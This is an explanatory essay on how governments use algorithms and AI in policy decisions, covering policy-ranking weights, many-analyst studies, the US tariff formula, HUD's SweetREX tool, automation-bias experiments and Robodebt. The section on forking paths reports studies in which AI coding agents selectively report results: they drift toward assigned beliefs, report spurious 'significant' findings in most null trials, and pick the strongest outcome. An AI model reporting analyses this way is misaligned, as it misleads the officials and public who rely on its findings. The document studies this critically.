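An official could use this system to justify one measure or eleven. Oddly, in the last column, eleven measures reduce the rated severity only slightly more than three do. Perhaps three well-chosen measures achieve most of what is possible, or perhaps a story in which the authorities have acted gets a milder rating almost regardless of how much they have done. The scores can't show which is true, because M measures how bad a fictional harm seems, and Barnett and colleagues are clear that it does not measure actual harm.

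Some important choices are not among the weights. The formula adds up the costs of all the measures in a set but averages their public ratings. Every extra measure makes the set score worse on cost, and it improves the public rating only if people rate it above the average of those already there. The researchers chose the average on purpose, so that the search would not simply select everything. That choice probably also explains why "equal" weights usually leave a single measure. For political manipulation, that measure was that technology companies should be transparent about how they collect and use data. A minister who saw only this result and a note that all three goals counted equally would have no reason to suspect that it depended on adding up costs but averaging ratings.

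The experts' veto is another such choice. Whenever cost had any weight, the system dropped any measure that even one of the four researchers judged impossible. It dropped a measure requiring social media companies to label AI-generated posts, on the grounds that nobody can reliably identify such posts. That is a reasonable view, but some platforms already label part of this material, and four other experts might have kept the measure. When cost had no weight, the veto didn't apply, and in two-thirds of those runs the system chose at least one measure that the experts had ruled out. Barnett and colleagues recommend excluding such measures from the start.

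The result also depends on whether harms are treated as one problem or several. When the researchers combined the three harms into one problem, equal weights yielded an average of eight of the 62 measures. Nearly three-quarters of these came from the list for political manipulation, and only two dealt with unemployment. A journalist worried about losing her job would be much better served if the government treated unemployment as a separate problem.

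Repeating the search often produced a different set of measures with a similar score, even with the same weights. The team considers this variety a useful starting point for discussion and describes the system as a proof of concept that should support policymakers and never replace them. No policymaker has tested it yet. The paper's great merit is that it sets out the weights, the averaging and the veto, so readers can challenge each one.

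### One dataset, many answers

The scores in a ranking are based on predicted effects, which come from statistical analysis, and careful analysts can get very different results from the same data. But people are more inclined to question the weights, which look political, than the scores, which look like facts.

In the standard demonstration, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams of human researchers the same international survey data and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for government social policies. The teams reported results from 1,253 statistical models. With each team weighted equally, a little over half of the results showed no clear effect, a quarter showed a clear negative effect and 17% showed a clear positive one. Of the teams' 89 conclusions, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported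 it and 12 were that the data could not test it.

The researchers had little reason to skew their results, because everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found. Breznau and colleagues then catalogued 107 decisions that several teams had made, such as which countries to include, and measured the researchers' expertise and beliefs. These factors together left about 95% of the variation in the estimates unexplained. Breznau and colleagues found no link between the results and the researchers' own views on immigration, although a later reanalysis by George Borjas and Breznau found one.

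In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses rather than one. The survey asked about six policy areas, from pensions to housing, and the data included more than one measure of immigration, so some of the spread comes from teams answering different questions. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) agree that researchers should specify their hypotheses carefully, but say they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, where researchers start with a given hypothesis and some data that seem to suit it. Engzell makes a good point about how to read the spread, but it is less reassuring for a government, because ministers also ask loosely worded questions and somebody has to choose which precise version to answer.

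That experiment took 161 researchers. In 2026 several groups ran similar ones at a small fraction of the cost with AI agents, programs that write and run their own analysis code. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) also addressed Engzell's objection by specifying the exact quantity every agent had to estimate. It collected nearly 5,000 runs on three datasets, and a separate AI auditor rejected about a third as unsound. The remaining runs still disagreed, even on the direction of the effect when agents tested whether people who watch more television news hold more consistent political views. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), AI agents given identical instructions and the same data also reached different conclusions, though the paper tested only one task.

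Sometimes one small decision explains most of the disagreement. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents ten years of trading records for a large American investment fund and asked, among other things, how the volume of trading had changed. The agents' estimates varied widely, and 95% of the variation came from whether an agent had counted dollars or shares. Both are normal measures of volume. A reader who saw only one agent's answer would probably not think to ask which measure it had used.

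Gao and Xiao next had AI reviewers criticise the reports, which left the spread almost unchanged. Then they showed the agents the five top-rated reports, and the spread collapsed, mostly because the agents copied them. Agreement between AI analysts is therefore weak evidence that they are right. The agents also tried a narrower range of methods than human teams had on similar questions, so a government that relied on a hundred copies of one model might see less disagreement than exists.

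A checklist of known choices would not catch everything. Bertran's team used one to classify what their agents had done, but *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 items they recovered did not fit it, and that at least one of these changed a conclusion.

### Can the person asking steer the result?

If many analyses are defensible, an adviser can pick one that suits the client. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether AI agents do this without being told to. They gave agents opposing beliefs on four disputed questions, including the one about immigration, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. The two sides' results were almost the same at first, then diverged. On immigration, the gap between them reached 72% of the gap between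 human researchers with opposing views.

The agents' notes show how this happened. Two agents found nearly the same small negative effect of immigration. The one with anti-immigration beliefs took it as support for them, while the one with pro-immigration beliefs attributed it to differences between countries and added controls. Both responses are reasonable, so the reports looked fine. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of them, and panels of human experts approved, by majority, 31 of the 40 they read. Reviewers who see only the finished report cannot tell whether its author tried 99 other models first.

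In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) repeated the immigration test in November 2026. The effect of the assigned beliefs was much the same with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that Miao's team had mainly used, but it disappeared with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna.

However, the newer models still report striking results too often. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of a job-support programme that had no effect, and asked agents for one compelling, defensible finding. A valid test should find a "significant" effect (one that would turn up by chance less than 5% of the time) in about one such trial in twenty. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one in 54% of trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. Officials often ask for a compelling finding, and few would think of this as asking for bias.

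In one case close to ordinary policy work, the researchers wrote to GPT-6-Luna posing as a pro-immigration think tank preparing a brief on public support for welfare. The agent tested six outcomes and reported the one with the "clearest negative estimate". It had picked the strongest result even though that result did not help the think tank's cause. To measure this tendency, the researchers reran the agent hundreds of times on parts of the data. It chose the same analysis about 2.4 times as often when the result looked strong. Correcting for this weakened the result, but it was still significant, so this kind of selection doesn't always make a finding false.

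Asking an AI agent to support a hypothesis can distort its conclusion even when its estimates hardly change. In Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues' *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), two agents worked on the same immigration question 20 times each. When the prompt told Claude Code to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, the share of its reports that supported the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, but its estimates stayed much the same. The main change was that it less often stated in advance what would count as support. Supportive reports from Codex, a rival agent, rose only from three to five out of 20. A minister who reads only the summary would be exposed to this distortion, which the tables alone would not reveal.

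Cheap AI analysis makes it easier both to search for a convenient result and to show that someone has done so. Gao and Xiao built a system in which one agent lists the choices behind a published finding, another removes the indefensible ones, and a third runs every combination of those that remain. They applied it to ten published studies, at a cost of tens of dollars each. The main finding failed the usual test of significance in every valid combination for two of the studies, and passed in 78% of combinations for the study that did best. A ministry could do the same with the numbers that go into a ranking. For the winter plan, this would replace a benefit score of 0.9 with a range, perhaps from 0.7 to 0.95, and show that care-home places and ward beds are too close to rank.

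### From 57 themes to nine

Much of what a government has to digest is text, such as consultation responses, reports and other countries' policies. Somebody has to decide what the documents are about before anyone can score options. In Turobov and Coyle's experiment, which Leam describes, each of four methods had to find the themes in 63 United Nations documents about AI, dated from 2017 to 2024.

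Five experts first read the documents themselves and noticed things the models missed, such as unstated assumptions. A statistical program grouped words that tend to appear together into 14 rough topics, with no quotations to support them. In the third method, a custom version of ChatGPT with written instructions labelled passages with 713 codes, each tied to a quotation that people could check. The researchers built 12 themes from these codes. They had to check ChatGPT's output throughout because it was sometimes spurious or failed to follow the instructions.

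The fourth method depended on human choices, although it looked fully automatic. A script sent each document to a GPT model and wrote the results to a spreadsheet without human intervention. Because the model processed each document separately, it returned 57 overlapping themes. Turobov and Coyle cut these to nine in two further passes, using criteria they wrote themselves. They write that whoever sets those criteria decides which themes exist.

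The criteria affect every later step in the pipeline. To take an invented example, if they fold "cost to small countries" into a broader theme, "international cooperation", nobody will list an option that deals with that cost, and changing the weights will not bring it back. The nine themes would look as if the software had found them in the documents. Turobov and Coyle conclude that automation moves the human choice to setting up the system and tidying up at the end, and that a better model would not settle who should write the criteria.

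The study used a model from 2024. A current one could read all 63 documents together and merge the themes itself, but it would still need a rule for deciding when two themes are the same. If nobody writes one, the model will apply a rule that nobody has seen. All four methods found the same core subjects, such as human rights and security, so the choice of method matters most for less prominent concerns.

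### A formula that outsiders could check

On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which handles American trade policy, published the formula for the rates in *Reciprocal tariff calculations*:

tariff rate = (m − x) / (ε·φ·m)

Here m is what the United States imports from a country and x is what it exports there, so m − x is the trade deficit. The Greek letters stand for two assumptions. The first, ε, is how strongly imports respond to prices. USTR set it at 4, so a 1% rise in price would cut imports by 4%. The second, φ, is how much of a tariff shows up in import prices. USTR set it at 0.25, so a 10% tariff would raise import prices by 2.5%.

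The formula gives the tariff rate at which the cut in imports equals the trade deficit. A tariff raises prices by φ times the tariff, which cuts imports by ε·φ·m times the tariff. This calculation leaves out any effect on exchange rates or American exports. More importantly, it treats a trade deficit with a country as a measure of that country's unfair barriers.

Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) pointed out the next day that the two assumptions cancel out, because 4 times 0.25 is 1. The rate is therefore just the deficit divided by imports. If the United States buys $100 billion of goods from a country and sells it $40 billion, the rate is 60%. The White House then halved the rates and set a minimum of 10%, so this country would face a 30% tariff.

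Economists soon found a problem with φ. In *Trump reciprocal tariffs calculations*, the Tax Foundation points out that USTR justified the low value with evidence about retail prices, but the formula needs the effect on import prices, which importers pay at the border. Shops can absorb part of a tariff, so retail prices rise much less. Critics put the right value at about 0.945. In *President Trump's tariff formula makes no economic sense*, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that the error inflated the rates about fourfold. With φ at 0.945, the imaginary country's 60% becomes about 16%. Halving this gives 8%, so the country would face the 10% minimum. The think tank also objects to the whole idea behind the formula, and changing φ would not resolve that objection.

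The choice of data also affected the rates. The National Taxpayers Union's *How to recalculate the reciprocal tariffs* notes that the formula used figures for 2024 alone, and that several countries' rates changed considerably when the *New York Times* averaged the years from 2020 to 2024. Iraq got a high rate because it sells the United States a lot of oil, but oil was exempt from the tariff, so the rate applied to Iraq's other exports.

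Social media users found that several chatbots suggested a similar calculation when asked for an easy way to set tariffs that would balance trade, and some concluded that officials had got the formula from a chatbot. Nobody has established this, and the similarity doesn't prove it, because dividing a deficit by imports is simple enough for a person to think of. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the formula on television, he mentioned the White House Council of Economic Advisers.

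Whoever or whatever came up with the formula, its publication let outsiders identify a doubtful number, find that it was based on the wrong kind of price and recalculate the rates within days. They could not have done so with a bare list of countries and percentages. But their criticism had little visible effect on policy. The president paused most of the higher rates a week after the announcement, as markets fell, and later replaced many of them through negotiations. The Supreme Court then ruled that the emergency law he had relied on does not authorise tariffs, but the case was about the president's powers, not the value of φ. By July 2026 the average American tariff was about 12%, down from an estimated 27% in April 2025 but still far above the 2.5% of January 2025.

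## How officials use a machine's recommendation

A person usually has to approve a recommendation before it takes effect. Governments tend to describe their AI tools as decision support, meaning that the tool advises and a person formally decides. They present that person as the safeguard against the tool's mistakes. How well the safeguard works depends partly on how hard the workflow makes it to disagree with the tool. The US housing department tried out one such tool in 2025, and its instructions to staff are now public.

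### Deletion as the default

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led until May 2025, wanted to find federal rules that agencies could repeal. Its associates at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) built an AI tool to do this and named it SweetREX after its main developer, Christopher Sweet. Their slides call it an "AI solution for regulation extermination". According to Wired's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*, Sweet had until recently been a third-year university student, and the tool ran mainly on Google's Gemini models.

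Democracy Forward, a legal group critical of the Trump administration, obtained the slides and the reviewer guide under freedom of information law. The group's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* dates the emails that circulated the guidance within HUD to late May and early June 2025.

The software gives a language model one section of a regulation at a time, along with the statutes that the section cites as its authority. HUD blacked out the instructions to the model, which are more than 8,000 words long. For each section, a row in a spreadsheet shows the model's answer on whether a statute requires the section, an explanation, and any clauses to cut if the section stays. An official then selects "agree", "disagree" or, if there is a procedural obstacle, "exclude".

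The guide released as part of HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* calls the proposed deletions "the default case". Some of an official's choices create more work than others.

| Model's finding | Official's response | Result | Reasons the official must write | What the official does next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statute requires the section | Agree | Keep | None | Looks for clauses to delete |
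| Statute requires the section | Disagree | Delete | About one sentence | Review ends |
| Statute does not require it | Agree | Delete | None | Review ends |
| Statute does not require it | Disagree | Keep | Three to four sentences | Looks for clauses to delete |

Officials who want to save a rule must explain why it is essential to the agency's mission, its legal obligations or the integrity of a programme. To delete a rule that the model would keep, they need to write only about one sentence. As the last column shows, every route to deletion ends the review, apart from some administrative boxes, while every route to keeping a section sends the official back to search it for clauses to cut.

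Suppose an official has 300 sections to review, a model recommends deleting 150 of them, and the official would keep 60 of those. If defending each of the 60 in writing takes ten minutes, disagreeing with the model takes ten hours, while agreeing to all 150 deletions requires no writing.

The spreadsheet also left little room for improving a rule. Its designers had limited the options to keep, delete or delete in part. Officials could request a small change of wording after a deletion, but substantial revisions belonged in other documents, and the guide allowed officials to mark a section as needing a rewrite only "as a last resort". An analyst asked about an outdated housing rule might well propose a simpler version instead.

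HUD gave its reviewers nine criteria for judging a rule. Four are legal, such as whether the rule has a clear basis in the best reading of the statute. Three are openly policy judgements: whether a rule's costs to private parties appear to outweigh its public benefits, whether it harms the national interest by impeding innovation or economic development, and whether it unduly burdens small businesses. Reasonable people disagree about all three, and the first needs evidence on costs and benefits. Yet the slide listing the model's inputs mentions only legal texts. DOGE planned to add economic estimates, but without them the model's answer can only be a guess based on the wording of the rule and whatever it learned in training.

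Congress often allows an agency to make rules without requiring any particular one. If the model finds that no statute requires a section, the agency may be free to repeal it, but somebody still has to work out whether repeal is a good idea. With the spreadsheet, that ordinary policy analysis falls to the official who objects.

This design has a reasonable defence. The president had ordered agencies to cut regulation, and an elected government may decide that agencies must justify keeping old rules. The guide states the default openly. Officials could see the model's explanation for each finding, lawyers and programme leaders had to sign off, and the written objections would leave a record. But DOGE also had a target for how many rules to cut, and nobody could have known it was right before reading them. Thubron, in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, describes a timetable under which agencies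 would finish their lists by 1 September and DOGE would combine them into a "delete list" of half of all federal regulations, about 100,000 rules.

### What happened at the housing department

DOGE claims in its slides that the tool cuts working time by 93% and lets staff produce 15 times as much. Much of the saving comes from automating legal research and drafting. The software would also group similar public comments on a proposed repeal and draft replies. A former Labor Department official quoted in FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* called the slides' baseline for this work "wildly incorrect", because it assumed people could review 100,000 comments in about a day when the work often took weeks. An estimate for consultation responses quoted by the Joseph Rowntree Foundation also suggests that the baseline is far too low. Correcting it would make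 the saving look larger. The bigger worry is that people who thought the job took a day may not have known what officials do in those weeks, and so may not have known what the software would leave out.

The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations* relays a *Washington Post* report in which a HUD employee said that, in a couple of places, the AI had misread the language and flagged a correct rule as going beyond the statute. A colleague quoted in Wired's *DOGE Put a College Student in Charge* thought the idea sounded crazy but appreciated something about the team's approach.

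The people who spoke to FedScoop had broader objections. The former Labor Department official thought a language model could not feasibly make reasoned judgements about how much authority Congress had given an agency. This may be too pessimistic, since newer models make fewer mistakes of the kind the HUD employee found. Another source worried that a model prompted to find rules to cut would find plenty of them. A more capable model would not solve that problem.

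HUD's spokesperson told the *Post* that the aim was "not to replace the judgement, discretion and expertise of staff" but to add to the process. The slides also repeat that policy and legal teams make all the decisions. A White House spokesperson said the work was at an early stage and that nobody had approved a single plan.

Nobody outside the government knows what effect the tool had on rules. DOGE reported in its slides that "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at HUD were completed in under two weeks, according to the *Post* text quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Claims about DOGE and AI* (2025). A decision on a section might be to keep it, and a decision to delete only starts a legal process, so the figure does not show that more than a thousand regulations were deleted, as some outlets reported. Three HUD employees confirmed that an AI tool had reviewed hundreds of lines of regulation,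 perhaps more than a thousand. FedScoop's source could not tell from the records or from the government's official journal whether HUD had written or repealed any rule because of SweetREX, and HUD's public inventory of its AI systems does not list the tool. HUD also withheld more than 100 documents about DOGE's use of AI there, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, on the grounds that prompts to an AI are part of its privileged internal deliberations.

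The most useful missing number is how often officials disagreed with the model. If they accepted 99% of its deletions, they may have approved them without checking, or they may have checked and found them correct. An agency can tell which only if it knows some of the right answers in advance, for example by planting errors for its reviewers to find.

### Do people trust a machine more than an expert?

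Researchers first documented automation bias among people such as pilots and clinicians. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) examined whether it also affects government decisions. They argued that a fair test must compare a machine's advice with the same advice from a human expert, since people may defer to anything that looks professional.

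Their participants played board members of a Dutch high school who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance, supposedly with 95% accuracy. Half the participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

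In the first study, of 605 Dutch adults, 11.5% of those advised by the algorithm dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, compared with 11.9% of those advised by the consultants. Roughly four in five in each group followed the written evaluation instead. Given the margin of error, the share following the algorithm could be anywhere from about 7% to 18%. The study could therefore have missed a modest difference between the groups, but most people clearly did not defer to the algorithm.

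The second study, with 904 people, tested for selective adherence, which means following a machine's advice mainly when it fits one's existing beliefs. For some participants, the researchers changed the low-scoring teacher's surname to El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Participants were more inclined to follow the score when it matched a negative stereotype, about equally whether the score came from the algorithm or the consultants.

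For the third study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recruited 1,345 Dutch civil servants. They again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. Shortly before the study, a scandal had broken over the Dutch tax authority's use of an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk in childcare benefit claims. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had not surveyed civil servants before the scandal for comparison, and officials may behave differently from the public in a survey about ethnic names.

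These studies are only partly reassuring. Participants made a single choice, with both pieces of evidence side by side, and rejecting the score took no more effort than accepting it. The HUD reviewers, by contrast, had long spreadsheets and had to write a paragraph for each rule they wanted to save. And if the score really was 95% accurate, most participants may have dismissed the wrong teacher by ignoring it.

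Researchers have also found selective adherence in real courtrooms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, which made pretrial risk assessments mandatory in 2011. Judges released more defendants at first, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years. They were more likely to override a low risk score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white one. In laboratory versions of the task, Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that members of the public followed an algorithm more closely when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. The overall rate at which a judge follows the scores can hide this bias, because a judge who follows half of them could be using judgement or prejudice.

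Training might help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Everyone tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. This design shows whether the advice moved people, which can only be inferred from the Dutch studies. The study also tested for algorithm aversion, the habit of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

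The cadets were better than the public at judging when to trust the algorithm. West Point teaches its students about AI and about decisions under pressure, so training may explain this, but the researchers accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers from a compulsory course, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. They also knew that they might use such systems in combat. A minister's office would need to find out whether a few hours of training have a similar effect on officials who did not choose a military career.

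### When the advice is wrong

Researchers need questions with known answers to measure how much harm bad advice does, because comparing a machine with an expert doesn't show this. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) wrote 770 difficult questions about California's rules for food stamps, which help poor households buy food. Two auditors checked each answer. Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles each answered 45 of the questions without looking anything up.

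The 31 caseworkers in the control group had no help and got 49% of the questions right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions into the test beforehand to control the chatbot's accuracy, which ranged from 53% for some caseworkers to 100% for others.

Even poor chatbots improved caseworkers' scores on average. Caseworkers scored 57% with a chatbot that was 53% to 73% accurate, and 76% with one that was at least 96% accurate. But wrong suggestions led caseworkers to give up answers they would otherwise have got right. On the 35 questions for which the researchers could compare right and wrong suggestions directly, a wrong one cut the share of correct answers from 38% to about 19%.

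| Questions | Right with no suggestion | Right after a correct suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion | Accuracy the chatbot needs to do more good than harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

The last column follows from the others. On easy questions, a correct suggestion adds about 10 points and a wrong one takes away about 45, so the chatbot has to be right more than four times in five to help overall. On hard questions, where caseworkers know little, almost any chatbot is better than none. The figure for easy questions is rough because there were only four of them. Still, it suggests that an agency should be most careful with AI advice on matters its staff already understand, even though managers may feel safest using it there.

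Caseworkers also ignored a lot of good advice. On hard questions, those with a perfect chatbot got only 65% right, when they could have got every one right by copying it. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". The same people trusted the chatbot both too much and too little because they could not tell which suggestions were good. Their impressions of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they reported following it about 70% of the time, almost regardless of its quality. Anyone who accepts a fixed share of advice more or less blindly will follow some bad suggestions and reject some good ones.

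The trial has some important limitations. Caseworkers could not consult a manual, as they normally can, and 37% of them failed an attention check, though their results were similar to everyone else's. They also advise applicants rather than decide claims. In 2025, a real chatbot designed for these caseworkers got 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions right, and 76% of a smaller set when it had to answer in its own words. Newer models would probably do better.

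### A popular tool with no measurable benefit

In unemployment claims, the worker and former employer often give conflicting accounts, and an official has to decide what else to ask them. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, built a tool for this with the state of Colorado. It suggests topics to follow up and drafts questions, which the official can edit, delete or add to. This is closer to an analyst's work than choosing the outcome would be, because the questions determine what evidence the official will have when deciding the claim.

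Eight officials worked through past claims from people who had left their jobs, using the tool in some weeks and not in others. They produced 788 drafts, and the state's quality reviewers compared drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

All eight officials called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. It saved them an average of four seconds per claim, which is indistinguishable from zero. It generated a first draft quickly, but on complicated claims the officials used the saved time to edit the draft. The questionnaires grew from 3.8 questions to 4.3, and the reviewers saw no overall improvement in quality.

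Comparing the tool only with past practice would have made it look successful by crediting it with improvements it did not cause. In 90 comparisons between questionnaires the model wrote alone and those the state had originally sent, reviewers preferred the model's in 54% and the originals in 31%. But they also preferred what officials wrote without AI during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. Those officials may have been better than average, had more time, or taken more care because researchers were watching. DOGE's claim of a 93% saving rests on even weaker evidence, because it compares the tool with estimates of how long people take.

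Two officials said the tool often helped them find topics they would have missed. Reviewers rated the drafts these two wrote without it well below their colleagues', but the gap disappeared when they used it. That would benefit claimants, whose chances shouldn't depend on which official handles their file, but two people are too few to be sure. Magesh and colleagues had to use a small model, Llama 3 8B, because claimants' data could not leave the state's own systems. A stronger model's output might need less editing.

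### Why the results differ

Officials probably often accept a machine's recommendation because disagreeing takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by a large group of scientists, cites an experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions on a data-labelling task. Those who had to supply a correction for each error they flagged engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. People with favourable attitudes to AI also missed more errors, while sceptics were more accurate.

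That finding bears on SweetREX, where officials had to defend a rule in writing to save it. Labelling data is dull, low-stakes work, though, and a housing lawyer who cares about a rule will write four sentences to save it. Requiring reasons only for saving a rule should matter more when nobody in the office feels strongly about it. The finding doesn't show that agencies should stop asking for reasons, since writing them down can expose a weak objection. HUD could have asked for the same three or four sentences whichever way the official decided.

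Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera reporting that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. After a few hundred good recommendations, checking the next one feels pointless. Caseworkers in Los Angeles did not adjust in this way, perhaps because 45 questions were too few, or because nobody told them which answers were right. Officials working on general policy rarely learn which recommendations were right either.

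A more accurate system can leave fewer errors overall, even if people check it less. If a system is wrong in 20% of cases and reviewers catch half of its errors, 10% of the decisions will be wrong. If a newer system is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers catch nothing, only 2% will be wrong. This is a strong argument for good tools when the cases are independent and somebody can count the errors. It is weaker for a tool like SweetREX, where one misreading of a statute could recur across hundreds of sections and every mistake might favor deletion.

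Years of experience made little difference among the caseworkers, so expertise may not explain the cadets' good performance. Wrong advice did the most damage on questions that most caseworkers could answer unaided. Knowing how a particular system tends to fail may be more useful than knowing the subject, and an agency can teach its staff about those failures.

The effect of stakes is harder to study because survey participants lose nothing by being wrong. A judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score may face public anger if that person reoffends, and a HUD official who repeatedly defended rules in 2025 might have worried about losing the job. Such pressures can make people follow a machine they don't believe, or reject a correct one. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, under extreme stress, rejected their combat system's correct identification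 of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down.

Nearly all of these findings come from decisions about individual cases or similar decisions, such as one teacher's contract, one defendant or one claim. The military experiment concerned a single target, and the labelling task had nothing to do with government. None of them tested people choosing between general policies. SweetREX does concern general policy, but there are no measurements of how its reviewers behaved. It also broke general policy into a thousand or so rows that an official could handle much like cases, so the experiments may be a better guide to SweetREX than to a minister weighing ward beds against care-home places. But an official who carefully checks each deletion row by row may never consider what removing them all would do to tenants.

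### The argument against relying on human oversight

Ben Green thinks that the usual response to these problems, requiring people to oversee the algorithms, makes them worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies expect, because they fail to spot bad advice and often override good advice for bad reasons. In his view, requiring oversight therefore gives a false sense of security. Agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have to defend on their merits, and when something goes wrong, they and the software's suppliers can blame the official who approved the result.

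Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The experiments since 2022 support his first step only in part. Caseworkers with a chatbot did much better than caseworkers without one, and the Dutch participants readily overrode a score. But overriding a score often doesn't prove good judgement, and the caseworkers would have done better still by copying any chatbot that was more than about 80% accurate, so in that trial human review of a good system mostly made the results worse. Green's critics could fairly answer that the caseworkers had no manual, no colleagues and less than a minute per question, which is not what most people mean by oversight.

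A different reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list others, such as giving reasons, treating the people affected with dignity, slowing the process and taking responsibility. Someone who is bad at spotting a wrong score may still be good at explaining a decision to the family it affects. The three scholars agree with Green that simply adding a person solves little, and they want lawmakers to specify what the person is there to do and design the job accordingly. This seems right, but an agency could still claim a vaguer purpose once tests show that its reviewers miss the errors.

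Some defenders of human oversight also fear what would replace it. In 2013, Michigan introduced a system to detect fraud in unemployment claims, and much of it ran without human review. It falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000. Even an imperfect reviewer would surely have stopped some of those accusations. Green objects to treating reviewers' presence as a reason to approve a system, but he does not propose removing them. Michigan's system would have failed his test as well.

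The more practical difficulty is that public approval for every algorithm would take time that small agencies don't have, and they might respond by calling their tools something else. But the evidence Green asks for need not take long to gather. HUD could have taken 50 sections whose legal status its lawyers had already settled, mixed in some that the model had misread, and counted how many of the misread sections its officials caught using the guide's columns and its default. The test would have taken a few days and shown whether the officials in charge of "all the decisions" were able to make them.

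For general policy, American law already provides something like the public review that Green wants. An agency that repeals a rule normally has to publish the proposal and consider comments. The guide asked SweetREX's reviewers to recommend a procedure for each deletion, either a full proposal for anything controversial or a faster "direct final rule" for changes that they expected nobody to oppose. An official who had accepted the model's reading of a statute without much thought would have little reason to expect opposition.

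## How people challenge a recommendation

Contestation means challenging a recommendation, or the reasons for it, with a real chance of changing the outcome, so a complaints form that nobody in power reads does not count.

Suppose that in the invented winter plan, software ranks care-home places first, and the manager of a rural hospital thinks this is wrong because every care home near her is full. She has to know that software produced the ranking, or she may assume that officials studied her area. She needs the reasons for the ranking to find out whether it took account of local vacancies. She needs the data and method to show that the figure for her county is two years old. She also needs standing, which is a recognised right to object, and enough time to do so before the ministry signs contracts. Finally, her objection has to reach someone who can change the plan.

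Officials, lawyers and rival departments can challenge a plan from inside government. They often hear of it while it is still easy to change, but they object in private, and their careers may depend on the people they contradict. Consultations, outside experts, legislatures and courts can challenge a plan in public, though usually after the government has committed to it. Official inquiries have examined both kinds of challenge in three cases from Australia, the Netherlands and England. The systems involved were much simpler than today's language models, but the obstacles people met had little to do with the technology.

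### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, aimed to recover welfare payments from people who had under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how software took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the agency asked the person to prove that they had reported correctly, and it demanded money from those who couldn't.

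Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and earns nothing while on benefits. She reports all of this correctly. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100.

| Period | Real earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings | Benefit she received | Benefit due according to the average | False debt per fortnight |
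| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 13 fortnights | $2,000 | $1,000 | None | None | None |
| Last 13 fortnights | $0 | $1,000 | $500 | $50 | $450 |

Averaging assigns her an income of $1,000 every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. Over 13 fortnights on benefits, she appears to owe $5,850, although she owes nothing. To prove this, she might need payslips from years earlier, because the scheme covered income as far back as the 2010–11 tax year.

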